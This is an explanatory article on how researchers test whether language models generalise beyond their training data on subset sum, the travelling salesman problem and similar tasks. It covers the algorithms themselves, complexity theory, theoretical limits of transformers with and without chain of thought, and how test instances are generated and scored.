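# Out-of-distribution generalisation of large language models on subset sum, the travelling salesman problem and other algorithmic tasks

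## The two problems and the question asked of language models

Subset sum and the travelling salesman problem (TSP) are two standard problems in computer science. In subset sum, the task is to find numbers in a given list of whole numbers that add up to a target. In the TSP, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once, given the distances between the cities. People can solve small examples of either problem by hand, but no known method solves every large example quickly.

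Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and the internet text they learn from includes explanations of how to solve both problems. A model that solves a small instance, meaning one concrete case of a problem such as a particular list with its target, may therefore have learned a procedure, a sequence of steps it applies to any instance. It may instead have relied on a memorised answer or on a surface pattern that holds only for instances resembling its training data. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers test models out of distribution, on instances that differ from the training data in some stated respect.

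### Subset sum

The list 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 with the target 26 has two solutions, 5 + 21 and 5 + 8 + 13.

The most direct way to find them is to try every subset. Each number is either in the subset or out of it, so five numbers give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 subsets to add up. Each additional number doubles the count.

Dynamic programming avoids much of this work by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. The algorithm goes through the list one number at a time and records, in a new row, every sum that the numbers so far can make. Each row contains the sums from the row above and the sums made by adding the new number to each of them.

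| Numbers allowed | Sums they can make, up to 26 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 3 |
| 3, 5 | 0, 3, 5, 8 |
| 3, 5, 8 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16 |
| 3, 5, 8, 13 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24, 26 |
| 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 | the same sums |

The target first appears when 13 is added to the list, because the row above already contains the sum 13, made from 5 and 8. Tracing back up the table in this way recovers the subset 5 + 8 + 13. The method saves work because equal sums, such as 8 and 3 + 5, share one entry and don't have to be extended separately.

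The saving depends on the size of the numbers as well as how many there are. For *n* numbers and a target *T*, a table with one column for each possible sum has about *n* × *T* cells. Multiplying every number in the example by a thousand, including the target, leaves the puzzle essentially the same but increases the table from 27 columns to 26,001. Complexity theorists call a running time proportional to *n* × *T* pseudo-polynomial.

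A much quicker rule is to go through the numbers from largest to smallest and take each one that keeps the total at or below the target. In the example, this rule takes 21, skips 13 and 8, and takes 5, which is correct. If 22 replaces 21, the rule takes 22 and then 3, and stops at 25, although 5 + 8 + 13 still makes 26. Such a rule is a heuristic, a fast method that usually gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one.

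### The travelling salesman problem

Suppose there are four cities, with A–B, B–C and C–D each 1 apart, A–C and B–D each 2 apart, and A–D 10 apart. The best-known heuristic for the TSP, nearest neighbour, always goes to the closest city not yet on the route. Starting from A, it visits B, then C, then D, and the return to A adds 10, for a total of 13. The best tour is A–B–D–C–A, with length 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6. Going from B to C instead of D saves 1 on that step, but the route must then end with the 10-unit trip from D to A. The mathematician Karl Menger, who studied the problem in the 1930s, observed that this rule does not always find the shortest route.

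The optimality gap expresses the loss as a percentage of the best length:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{length found} - \text{best length}}{\text{best length}} = \frac{13 - 6}{6} \approx 117\%.$$

Nearest neighbour does unusually badly in this example because the direct road from A to D is more than three times as long as the detour through C, which cannot happen with straight-line distances. For cities placed at random on a plane, it gives tours that are on average about 25% longer than the shortest. The result also depends on the starting city and on how ties are broken. If it starts from B and goes first to A, the rule finds the tour of length 6.

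Checking every round trip is easy here because four cities allow only three different ones, ignoring direction and starting point. Their lengths are 6, 13 and 15. For *n* cities the number of round trips is (*n* − 1)!/2, which is 20,160 for nine cities.

The standard exact shortcut is again dynamic programming. Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published it in 1962, and it is usually called Held–Karp. For each set of cities and each choice of last city, a table stores the length of the shortest path that starts at A, passes through the whole set and ends at that last city. In the example, the shortest path from A through B that ends at D has length 3, and extending it to C gives 4. The only other path through the same three cities that ends at C is A–D–B–C, with length 13, so the table keeps only the 4. Once the entries cover all the cities, adding the distance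 back to A to each and taking the smallest total gives the length of the best tour, which is 4 + 2 = 6. The method needs on the order of $n^2 2^n$ steps, far fewer than the number of tours when *n* is large, though the table becomes very big.

Two other heuristics recur in tests of language models. Insertion starts from a small loop and adds the remaining cities one by one wherever they lengthen it least. From the loop A–B–C–A, of length 4, placing D between B and C adds 2, while the other two places add 9 and 11. Choosing the smallest increase gives the best tour here. Local improvement starts from a complete tour and tries to shorten it. Its simplest form, 2-opt, removes two roads and reconnects the pieces the other way round, keeping the change if the tour gets shorter. In the nearest-neighbour tour of length 13, replacing B–C and D–A with B–D and C–A reduces the length to 6. On larger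 maps, this process can stop at a tour that no single exchange improves but that is still not the best.

### What "hard" means here

Checking a proposed subset is easy. Given 5, 8 and 13, one confirms that all three are on the list and that they add up to 26, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that one can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The questions "Does some subset add up to 26?" and "Is there a tour of length at most 6?" both belong to NP.

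A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for them all. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. The yes-or-no versions of subset sum and of the TSP with whole-number distances are both NP-complete. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, and its answers are harder to check, because adding up a tour's length is simple but does not show that no shorter tour exists.

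Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it. It is no longer safe to assume, as many older texts do, that these problems need exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values for *n* variables to satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes a number of steps exponential in *n*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier.

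These results change the theory but not practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is equivalent to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A refutation also does not imply that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. That would require a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, which would be a much stronger result.

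NP-hardness concerns how the work grows on the worst instances, so it does not explain a language model's failures on small ones. In 2006 researchers found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points on a microchip, after about 136 years of processor time. Researchers often test language models on instances with fewer than 25 numbers or ten cities, which an ordinary program solves exactly in moments.

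### How a model receives an instance and answers it

A language model takes in and produces text, so someone first has to write the instance as text. *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a plain format. Its subset sum prompt contains a one-sentence description of the task, a list of numbers separated by spaces, and a target. One sample input is the list 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 38, 44, 50, 56 with target 240. For the TSP, the model receives the number of cities and a grid of distances, and has to return the cities in the order visited, starting from city 0. The four-city example would become the rows 0 1 2 10, 1 0 1 2, 2 1 0 1 and 10 2 1 0, and the correct reply would be 0, 1, 3, 2. The model receives the grid as one long string, so it has to infer from position alone that the 10 at the end of the first row is the distance from A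 to D.

The same problem can be presented in different formats. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) presents each instance both in textbook language and as an everyday situation. It covers the TSP and knapsack, in which each item has a weight and a value and the aim is to pack the greatest total value under a weight limit. Subset sum is the special case of knapsack in which every item's value equals its weight.

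A model can answer at once, without showing any working. Duchnowski and colleagues prompt for this by giving one example with its best answer, followed by the new instance to solve. Any search must then happen inside the network, before the answer appears.

It can also first write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps leading to the answer. The model uses the steps it has already written to produce the next one, so the chain works like scratch paper, on which a model could in principle write out the rows of the subset-sum table. The usual way to prompt a chain is to add the sentence "Let's think step by step", which both groups take from work by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues in 2022. Another way, from Jason Wei and colleagues in the same year, is to show a worked example with its steps. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering.

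Finally, the model can write a program and leave the calculation to a computer. In the version that Duchnowski and colleagues tested, the model translates the instance into an integer linear program, a set of linear conditions on whole-number unknowns, and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. For the list above, the condition would be

$$3x_1 + 5x_2 + 8x_3 + 13x_4 + 21x_5 = 26, \qquad x_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

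where $x_i = 1$ means that the *i*-th number is in the subset. A correct result here is evidence that the model recognised the problem and translated it properly. The search was Gurobi's. If the model instead writes out the dynamic-programming loop itself, it has stated a procedure that runs on lists of any length, which still leaves open whether it could carry out those steps in its own text.

### Scoring the answers

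Duchnowski and colleagues sorted direct answers into four groups: incompatible, erroneous, suboptimal and optimal. A program cannot read an incompatible answer as a solution. An erroneous answer is readable but breaks a rule of the problem, as when a tour leaves out a city. Suboptimal and optimal answers are both feasible. Their main measure, optimisation accuracy, is the share of instances for which the model gives an optimal answer.

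In subset sum with an exact target, an answer is either right or wrong. If the target is 26, the subset 3 + 21 is wrong even though its sum, 24, is close. 13 + 13 reaches the target but is also wrong, because it uses one number twice.

For the TSP, the optimality gap distinguishes a tour 2% too long from one 117% too long, while accuracy counts both as failures. But the gap is meaningful only for feasible answers. In the four-city example, the loop A–B–C–A has length 4, so someone who forgot to check for the missing city would record a gap of minus 33%. Leaving out infeasible answers also distorts the result, because a model that returns one perfect tour and nine invalid ones would have an average gap of zero. For this reason, Duchnowski and colleagues did not report gaps. A study that does report them also needs to give the share of feasible answers.

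A model's accuracy should also be compared with that of random guessing and simple heuristics. A random guess among the three possible tours of four cities is right a third of the time. Simple heuristics do well on small instances. On Duchnowski and colleagues' 150 random TSP instances, with four to nine cities, nearest neighbour found the best tour 30.7% of the time. For knapsack instances of 4 to 24 items, taking items in order of value per unit of weight was optimal 75.3% of the time. A model with similar scores may have learned nothing more elaborate than these rules.

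### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model solves the subset sum problem for the list 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 with target 26. Changing a few numbers should hurt its performance badly if it remembers this puzzle or one very like it, but should matter little if it has learned the table method. Qi and colleagues estimated how far a model relies on memorisation by measuring how much its accuracy drops between numbers typical of those it knows and unfamiliar numbers in lists of similar length. They counted the drop as zero if accuracy did not fall.

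The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker when the unfamiliar numbers are also larger. Language models read text in short chunks called tokens, and a long number may be split into several, which makes even correct steps harder to carry out. Qi and colleagues kept their numbers below 10,000 partly to limit this. The table method also takes more work on larger numbers, because fewer subsets share a sum and the rows get longer. A model that had learned this method could therefore lose some accuracy on larger numbers, while one that tried every subset would still have the same number to check.

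Another test changes the wording of a problem but keeps the underlying instance the same. For example, Duchnowski and colleagues rewrote the TSP as the task of planning a circular seating arrangement that keeps hostile delegates apart, where "distance" stands for the tension between neighbours. They reasoned that a model which works problems out should do about equally well on the textbook and everyday versions of the same instance, while one that recites should do better on the textbook version, because its solution methods are widely available online. Lower accuracy on the everyday version could mean that the model is reciting, or that it has a sound procedure but doesn't recognise that the seating plan calls for it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two cases. In both, the model's competence depends on familiar wording, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on a problem of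 their own.

Accuracy can fall on larger instances either because a model is reciting or because it follows the right procedure with occasional slips. A procedure for subset sum has the same steps for fifty numbers as for five, only more of them, so a model that has learned one should cope with instances larger than any in its training, where stored answers are of no use. Duchnowski and colleagues therefore count falling accuracy on larger instances as one piece of evidence for recitation. Occasional slips also lower accuracy as the number of steps grows. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and the slips are independent, a calculation of 100 steps is correct only about 37% of the time. The shape of the decline helps to distinguish the two explanations. Slips produce a gradual fall that follows the number of steps, while a sudden collapse just past the largest training size suggests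 that the model relies on patterns tied to that size.

Few models are likely to be at either extreme. Qi and colleagues cite Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), who found that models did worse on altered versions of familiar tasks than on the originals, but still better than chance, and concluded that generalisation and memorisation lie on a continuum. The two problems show what the middle of that continuum could look like. Taking the largest number that still fits solves the original list. It also solves Qi and colleagues' sample input, where it picks 56, 50, 44, 38 and 32, skips 26, and finishes with 20. It fails when the 21 in the original list is changed to 22. A model that had learned this rule would pass many tests on unseen lists without recalling the answers, but would still lack a method that works on every list.

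A model's wrong answers are often the best evidence of whether it has learned an algorithm or only the form of the answers. A model that has learned nearest neighbour should return a feasible tour for any number of cities, and its mistakes should be the ones that rule produces, such as the tour of length 13 from A. A model that has learned only what written tours look like is more likely to repeat a city or leave one out.

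## What a language model could compute in principle

A model's failure on subset sum or the TSP shows a failure to learn only if some model of that kind could have succeeded. To find out what is possible, theorists study the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, mathematically. They ask which problems it could solve with the best possible weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

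### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position collect information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, and after the last layer the model outputs one token. A longer input means more arithmetic in each layer but not more layers, so an 80-layer model uses 80 layers whether its input is a list of five numbers or five hundred.

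This limits any method whose steps depend on one another. The subset-sum table fills each row from the row above, so a model that spent one layer on each row would run out of layers at the 81st number. A method with fewer dependent steps might still exist, so theorists need a more general argument. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how they compare the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed depth, a size that grows polynomially with the input, and gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

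Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points on a map of one-way roads. It also excludes subset sum and the TSP unless P = NP, because an ordinary computer can evaluate TC⁰ circuits in polynomial time. But this limit applies to a single network that must handle inputs of every length. A large enough network could in principle store the answers to all instances up to some fixed size, so the limit does not explain a wrong answer on a list of seven numbers.

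### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token joins the input for the next pass through the layers. If *f*(*x*) is the token that the network produces after the text *x*, and a dot means joining texts together, the text after *k* + 1 steps is

$$f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x)\cdot f(f^k(x)).$$

The network still has 80 layers, but it now runs them once per token, and each pass can build on the tokens that earlier passes produced. It could therefore, in principle, compute a table with more than 80 rows.

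Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. A number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little. A number proportional to the length itself lets a transformer imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of one of a fixed number of states. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their general result is

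$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2),$$

where CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the class of problems that some transformer solves with *t*(*n*) written steps on inputs of length *n*. TIME is the corresponding class for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The left half comes from a construction in which each written token records one step of the machine. This construction needs a somewhat idealised transformer, in which attention spreads evenly over the positions with the top score, no position attends to itself, and the network can normalise selected parts of a vector. The right half does not need these features, because it only requires a computer to run the transformer. Both halves assume that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows with the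 logarithm of the total text length.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the number of chain-of-thought steps from *r*(*n*) to *r*(*n*)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, strictly enlarges the class of solvable problems, provided *r*(*n*) is at least *n* and reasonably well behaved. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports the same kind of gain in experiments on three arithmetic tasks whose steps must be done in order. Transformers could express the correct function for these tasks only with a chain of thought.

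The right half of the formula limits what a chain can do for NP-hard problems. If some transformer solved every instance of subset sum with a chain of polynomial length, P would equal NP, because a computer could run that transformer in polynomial time and subset sum is NP-complete. The same goes for the TSP, since the shortest tour shows whether a tour within any given length exists. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every algorithm for a problem needs *t*(*n*) steps, no chain can be shorter than about *t*(*n*)/*n*². Training cannot remove these limits, because the argument covers every possible setting of the weights.

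The theorem is less restrictive than Duchnowski and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a reason to doubt that chains of thought can cover most reasoning problems. In the theorem, *n* is the length of the input as written, so the number 18,304 counts as five digits. If the target is small, say no more than the square of the number of items, the subset-sum table has polynomial size and a chain could contain all of it. A model could also use short chains to solve almost every instance that anyone is likely to generate, and fail only on rare ones.

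### Counting the steps

For instances of the sizes that researchers use, actual counts are more informative than growth rates.

| Instance | Trying everything | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 7 numbers, target 18,304 | 127 subsets | about 128,000 cells |
| 40 numbers, target 1,000 | about 10¹² subsets | 40,000 cells |
| 10 cities | 181,440 tours | about 100,000 steps |
| 50 cities | about 3 × 10⁶² tours | about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps |

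The figures in the first row are 2⁷ − 1 non-empty subsets and 7 × 18,304 cells, and those in the second are 2⁴⁰ subsets and 40 × 1,000 cells. For the TSP, the right-hand column is the Held–Karp count, *n*² × 2ⁿ.

The two subset-sum instances call for different methods. With seven numbers, a model can check every subset, which takes about 2,500 tokens at 20 tokens per subset. With forty numbers and a small target, only the table is practical. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, the longest text that a model can take into account at once. That allows about six tokens for each of the 40,000 cells, but only two for each of the 128,000 in the first row. A model can save space by writing down only the sums that occur, and seven numbers have at most 128 sums.

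That saving disappears for forty twelve-digit numbers, because few subsets share a sum. A known shortcut splits the list in half and looks for two sums, one from each half, that add up to the target, but each half still has about a million sums. A model writing a thousand steps of the Held–Karp algorithm per second would need roughly 90 million years to solve the travelling salesman problem for 50 cities.

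So when a model solves a large instance in its own text, it has not used any of these exact methods. Either a heuristic happened to find the best answer or the instance was easy, as large instances often are. For example, forty numbers between 1 and 1,000 have about 10¹² subsets but at most 40,001 different sums, so each sum has an average of at least 27 million subsets. If the target is in the middle of the range, one can add numbers until the total is close and then swap a few to correct it. The specialised solvers behind the record TSP tours rule out most possibilities early, and how much they can rule out also depends on the instance.

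Even a model that generalises can only be expected to solve problems within its computational limits. Nearest neighbour on 50 cities compares 1,225 distances (49, then 48, and so on), which fits easily in a chain of thought, so it is fair to expect a model that has learned the rule to apply it at that size. The subset-sum table remains practical for longer lists only while the target stays small. Failing to find the shortest tour of 50 cities is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model with a sound procedure would usually fail too.

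### Two or three numbers with a given sum

Subset sum is quick to search when the subset may contain only two or three numbers, since a hundred numbers form only 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Even for these small versions, there is a limit on what a language model can compute that is unrelated to NP-hardness.

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies two problems, pair matching and triple matching. In pair matching, the transformer receives *N* whole numbers and must mark each $x_i$ for which the list contains an $x_j$ such that $x_i + x_j$ is divisible by a fixed number *M*. In triple matching, it must mark each $x_i$ for which the list contains an $x_j$ and an $x_k$ such that $x_i + x_j + x_k$ is divisible by *M*.

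A single attention unit can do pair matching. Attention gives every pair of positions a score and collects information mainly from the positions that score highest. Sanford and colleagues place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to its value, so that the score for a pair is a large constant times

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x_i+x_j)}{M}\right).$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when *M* divides the sum. With *M* = 26, the numbers 5 and 21 give 1, while 5 and 13 give about −0.35. The large constant then directs nearly all the attention to true partners.

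Triples don't fit this scheme, because attention scores only pairs. For a single layer with *H* attention units, vectors of size *m* inside each unit and *p* bits of precision, Sanford and colleagues proved that triple matching is impossible on long lists whenever

$$mpH \le \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

for a certain constant *c*. The layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the list. Their proof divides the list between two people. If a small layer could match triples, the two could use it to find out whether their sets overlap while exchanging only a few bits, which is known to be impossible. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, showed that unlimited precision does not help a small single layer. They also designed a form of attention that scores three positions together, which solves triple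 matching in one layer.

The question is open for real models, which have dozens of layers. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that adding layers does not help unless the network grows with the list. The evidence is mixed, because two layers are enough for the restricted version of triple matching that their proof relies on. Two layers are also enough when two of the three numbers are next to each other, because the first layer can add neighbours and the second can match pairs.

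A modest number of written steps removes the obstacle. Tomlinson and colleagues ask whether any two numbers in a list combine with the last one to give a multiple of *M*. A chain of thought can write down, for each number, the partner it would need, which turns the task into a series of pair matchings. This takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. They proved that no shorter chain works, assuming that each new token can draw only a fixed amount of information across any dividing line in the text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved consistently with this result. On lists of up to 101 numbers, it was almost always right with reasoning on, using a number of tokens that grew about linearly, and did no better than guessing with reasoning off.

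Such lower bounds depend on how the theorist idealises the transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) assumes that attention picks out single positions instead of averaging over many. Under that assumption, parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s) needs a chain as long as the input, whereas it needs no chain in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) bounds the accuracy that any transformer can reach without the content of its chain. A transformer can beat that ceiling only if the tokens of its chain build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input, so filler text of the same length would not be enough. For subset sum with subsets of any size, and for the TSP, the case for long chains still depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

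### From what exists to what training finds

These theorems show only whether suitable weights exist. Training has to find those weights from a limited set of examples, usually short ones. If the examples are lists of up to ten numbers, a network that handles only those lengths fits them as well as one that handles every length.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for predicting when a trained transformer will generalise to longer inputs. The rule uses a version of RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer and loops are forbidden. This version, RASP-L, also forbids operations that a transformer can represent but has trouble learning, chiefly arithmetic on positions. A program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not jump to the middle of the input. The rule,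 called the RASP-L conjecture, is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

The conjecture matched their experiments with small transformers. The models generalised to longer inputs when counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string of distinct symbols, but not on addition, parity or copying a string with repeated symbols. Writing out intermediate steps helped when a simple program could then compute each step, as with a running parity, but a natural-looking scratchpad for finding the most frequent symbol made results worse. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds the missing loop to the architecture by running the same layers as many times as the problem requires, which also improved performance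 on longer inputs.

For these two problems, the conjecture suggests that the layout of the text matters as much as the algorithm. If a model writes each row of the subset-sum table as a string of yes-or-no marks, then to decide whether the sum 26 is reachable after adding 13, it must read the mark 13 places to the left in the row above. This requires arithmetic on positions, and the distance changes with each number. If the row lists the sums themselves, the model can search it for 13 (26 − 13), which attention does easily. A grid of TSP distances also requires arithmetic on positions, while a list with entries such as "A–D 10" does not.

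Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. This learner sees the correct output for every input up to length *n*/2 and picks a network that reproduces them all with a near-minimal complexity penalty. If the task belongs to a certain class, the chosen network is also correct up to length *n*, once *n* is large enough. The class includes everything expressible in C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. The class excludes copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. In tests on 17 simple formal languages, trained transformers generalised to longer strings for the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed to do so for the other four.

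Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute a training length sufficient for length generalisation for C-RASP programs in general, even with only two layers. For transformers with fixed precision, they found an exponential bound and showed that it cannot be improved. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes C-RASP as the most predictive account available. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds rates that combine the number of training examples with their length, but it remains open whether these can yield realistic figures for an actual network.

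Real training also differs from the idealised learner. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for NP-hard problems. It considers the idealised learner when it trains on chains of thought as well as answers. With a fixed vocabulary, the problems that this learner can extend to longer inputs all lie in TC⁰, the class that a transformer can already reach without writing any steps. The extra power that Merrill and Sabharwal found is therefore not guaranteed to extend beyond the training lengths.

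Kraus and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two operations, copying arbitrary text and finding the latest value of something that the chain has recorded several times. They give each memory cell its own label, called a signpost token, and record only changes in value, so the model can work out the current value by counting. If the supply of labels grows with the problem, the learner can extend any computation to longer inputs, using a chain whose length is proportional to the computation's running time. Improving a TSP tour by repeated 2-opt exchanges requires both operations. After each exchange the model has to copy out the new tour, so every city appears in several versions of the tour, and only the last version is current.

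## How out-of-distribution test sets are built

The theory of length generalisation covers only tests with longer inputs than the training data. Researchers also change the numbers, the map, the difficulty, the wording or the rules, or switch to another problem. The table gives examples for a model trained on lists of ten numbers up to 100 and on maps of ten cities scattered evenly over a square.

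| What changes | Subset sum | TSP |
|---|---|---|
| Size | forty numbers up to 100 | thirty cities |
| Number range | ten numbers up to 9,999 | distances in the thousands instead of the tens |
| Layout | ten numbers all between 80 and 100 | ten cities in two tight clusters, or ten real towns |
| Difficulty at the same size | a target that only one subset reaches | a map on which nearest neighbour does badly |
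| Wording or rules | loading a van to an exact weight, or permission to reuse numbers | a seating plan, or a route that need not return to its start |
| Problem | knapsack | routes for several delivery vans |

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A model that relies on memorised patterns should do worse after most of these changes, but one that has learned a procedure may also do worse, for reasons that depend on the change.

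On larger instances, a model may reach its output limit before it finishes. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 25 NP-complete problems, each with increasing levels of difficulty. On 3-SAT, most errors of the open reasoning model QwQ-32B were replies with no readable answer, mainly because the model reached its limit of 7,500 tokens while still reasoning. *BeyondBench* (2025) cites an argument, made in reply to earlier studies, that output limits and ambiguous instructions explain many supposed failures of reasoning. An error count that includes unfinished answers is therefore a poor measure of what the model has learned.

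A new number range gives the numbers more digits and changes how many solutions an instance has, as calculated later in this section. A new layout can make an instance easier or harder. If all the numbers lie between 80 and 100, a target of 450 requires exactly five of them, which rules out most subsets. On a clustered map, many distances are short and nearly equal, so small arithmetic errors are more likely to change which city looks closest.

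Real maps usually differ from the training data in several respects at once. The standard collection, TSPLIB, dates from 1991. In *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested route-finding networks, which are not language models, on 70 TSPLIB maps. The networks were originally trained on evenly scattered cities. One of them, POMO, produced tours that were on average 5.8% too long on maps with fewer than 200 cities and 72% too long on maps with 1,000 or more. Separating the effect of layout from that of size would require a comparison with evenly scattered maps of the same sizes.

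*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) varied the difficulty of 3-SAT formulas separately from the number of variables by changing the number of conditions per variable. The formulas had at most ten variables. Adding conditions also lengthened the prompt, so difficulty did not vary independently of prompt length. Random formulas with few conditions per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with many nearly never do. The change happens at about 4.27 conditions per variable, and solver programs take longest near that point. GPT-4o and three other models of early 2025 fell to about 10% accuracy there. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones.

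Hazra and colleagues conclude that the models struggle when statistical shortcuts are missing. This is reasonable, but a sound search that stops too early would also fail most often where solver programs take longest. Guessing accounts for part of the difference too. A random assignment satisfies a three-part condition with probability 7/8, so with ten variables, a random guess succeeds about 26% of the time on ten conditions and about 0.3% of the time on 43. Guessing explains R1's results less well, because R1's accuracy hardly depended on the share of assignments that satisfied every condition.

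Rewording a problem leaves the instance intact, so if a model fails on the new wording, the main explanation other than memorisation is that it did not recognise the problem. Changing the rules can alter the problem itself. In subset sum, for example, if the model may use each number in the list 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 as often as it likes, threes and fives alone can make every target from 8 upwards, and almost no search is needed. Success under the new rule would then be weak evidence that the model has a general method.

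Failure on an unseen problem is the weakest evidence of memorisation, since even a perfect procedure for the TSP does not help with many other tasks. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten optimisation problems, then tested it on mathematics, logic, general knowledge and instruction-following, which they call out-of-distribution. Those subjects were new relative to the optimisation training, but the model's earlier training had certainly included them. Higher scores on these tests could come from better habits, such as following the requested format, without any transfer of a method for solving optimisation problems.

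### A generator, step by step

Most of the recent tests come from a program that can produce any number of instances. For subset sum, the program first draws a list of numbers, such as 7, 19, 24, 38, 41, 56, 63, 72, 85, 90.

For the TSP, the generator draws a map of cities. The simplest method gives each city two random coordinates, which spreads the cities evenly. To make a clustered map, the generator picks a few random centres and scatters cities around each. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the generators. They briefly retrained a route-finding network on each generator's maps, tested it on real maps, and kept the generators that led to the smallest optimality gaps. This procedure selects generators whose maps are useful for training, which need not be the maps that look most like real ones.

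Next, the program has to guarantee a solution, because a random target often has none. Ten numbers up to 9,999 have at most 1,024 different subset sums, counting the empty subset, while their total is about 50,000 on average. A random target in that range is reachable only about 2% of the time. *Branching proofs of infeasibility in low density subset sum problems* (2008) makes the general point that *n* numbers can reach at most 2ⁿ targets, so most targets are out of reach when the numbers are large. To plant a solution, the program picks a random subset, say 19, 41, 63 and 85, and gives the model only its sum, 208.

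If the program that plants solutions always picks the first four numbers, or always half of the list, a model can learn that pattern instead of searching. If every instance has a planted solution and the question is only whether one exists, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. Yang and colleagues ask for the solution itself, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer without reasoning.

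The shortest-tour version of the TSP needs no planting, because every complete map has a shortest tour. If the question sets a limit, such as a tour of length at most 100, the program can first choose a tour and give its roads distances that add up to 100 or less. The remaining distances should not all be much longer, because the nearest-neighbour method would then follow the planted tour.

The third step is to obtain a reference answer. A planted subset is correct by construction, but a planted tour is only known to be short enough, so finding the shortest tour requires a solver. An exact program can find it on small maps. For larger ones, *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used LKH, a specialised heuristic. On Zhu and colleagues' 70 TSPLIB maps, a version of LKH came within 0.01% of the best known lengths on average.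 Li and colleagues used a simpler reference, nearest neighbour from several starting cities followed by 2-opt. A weak reference makes the model's tours look better than they are. If the reference tour is 5% too long, a tour that is 10% too long appears to be less than 5% too long.

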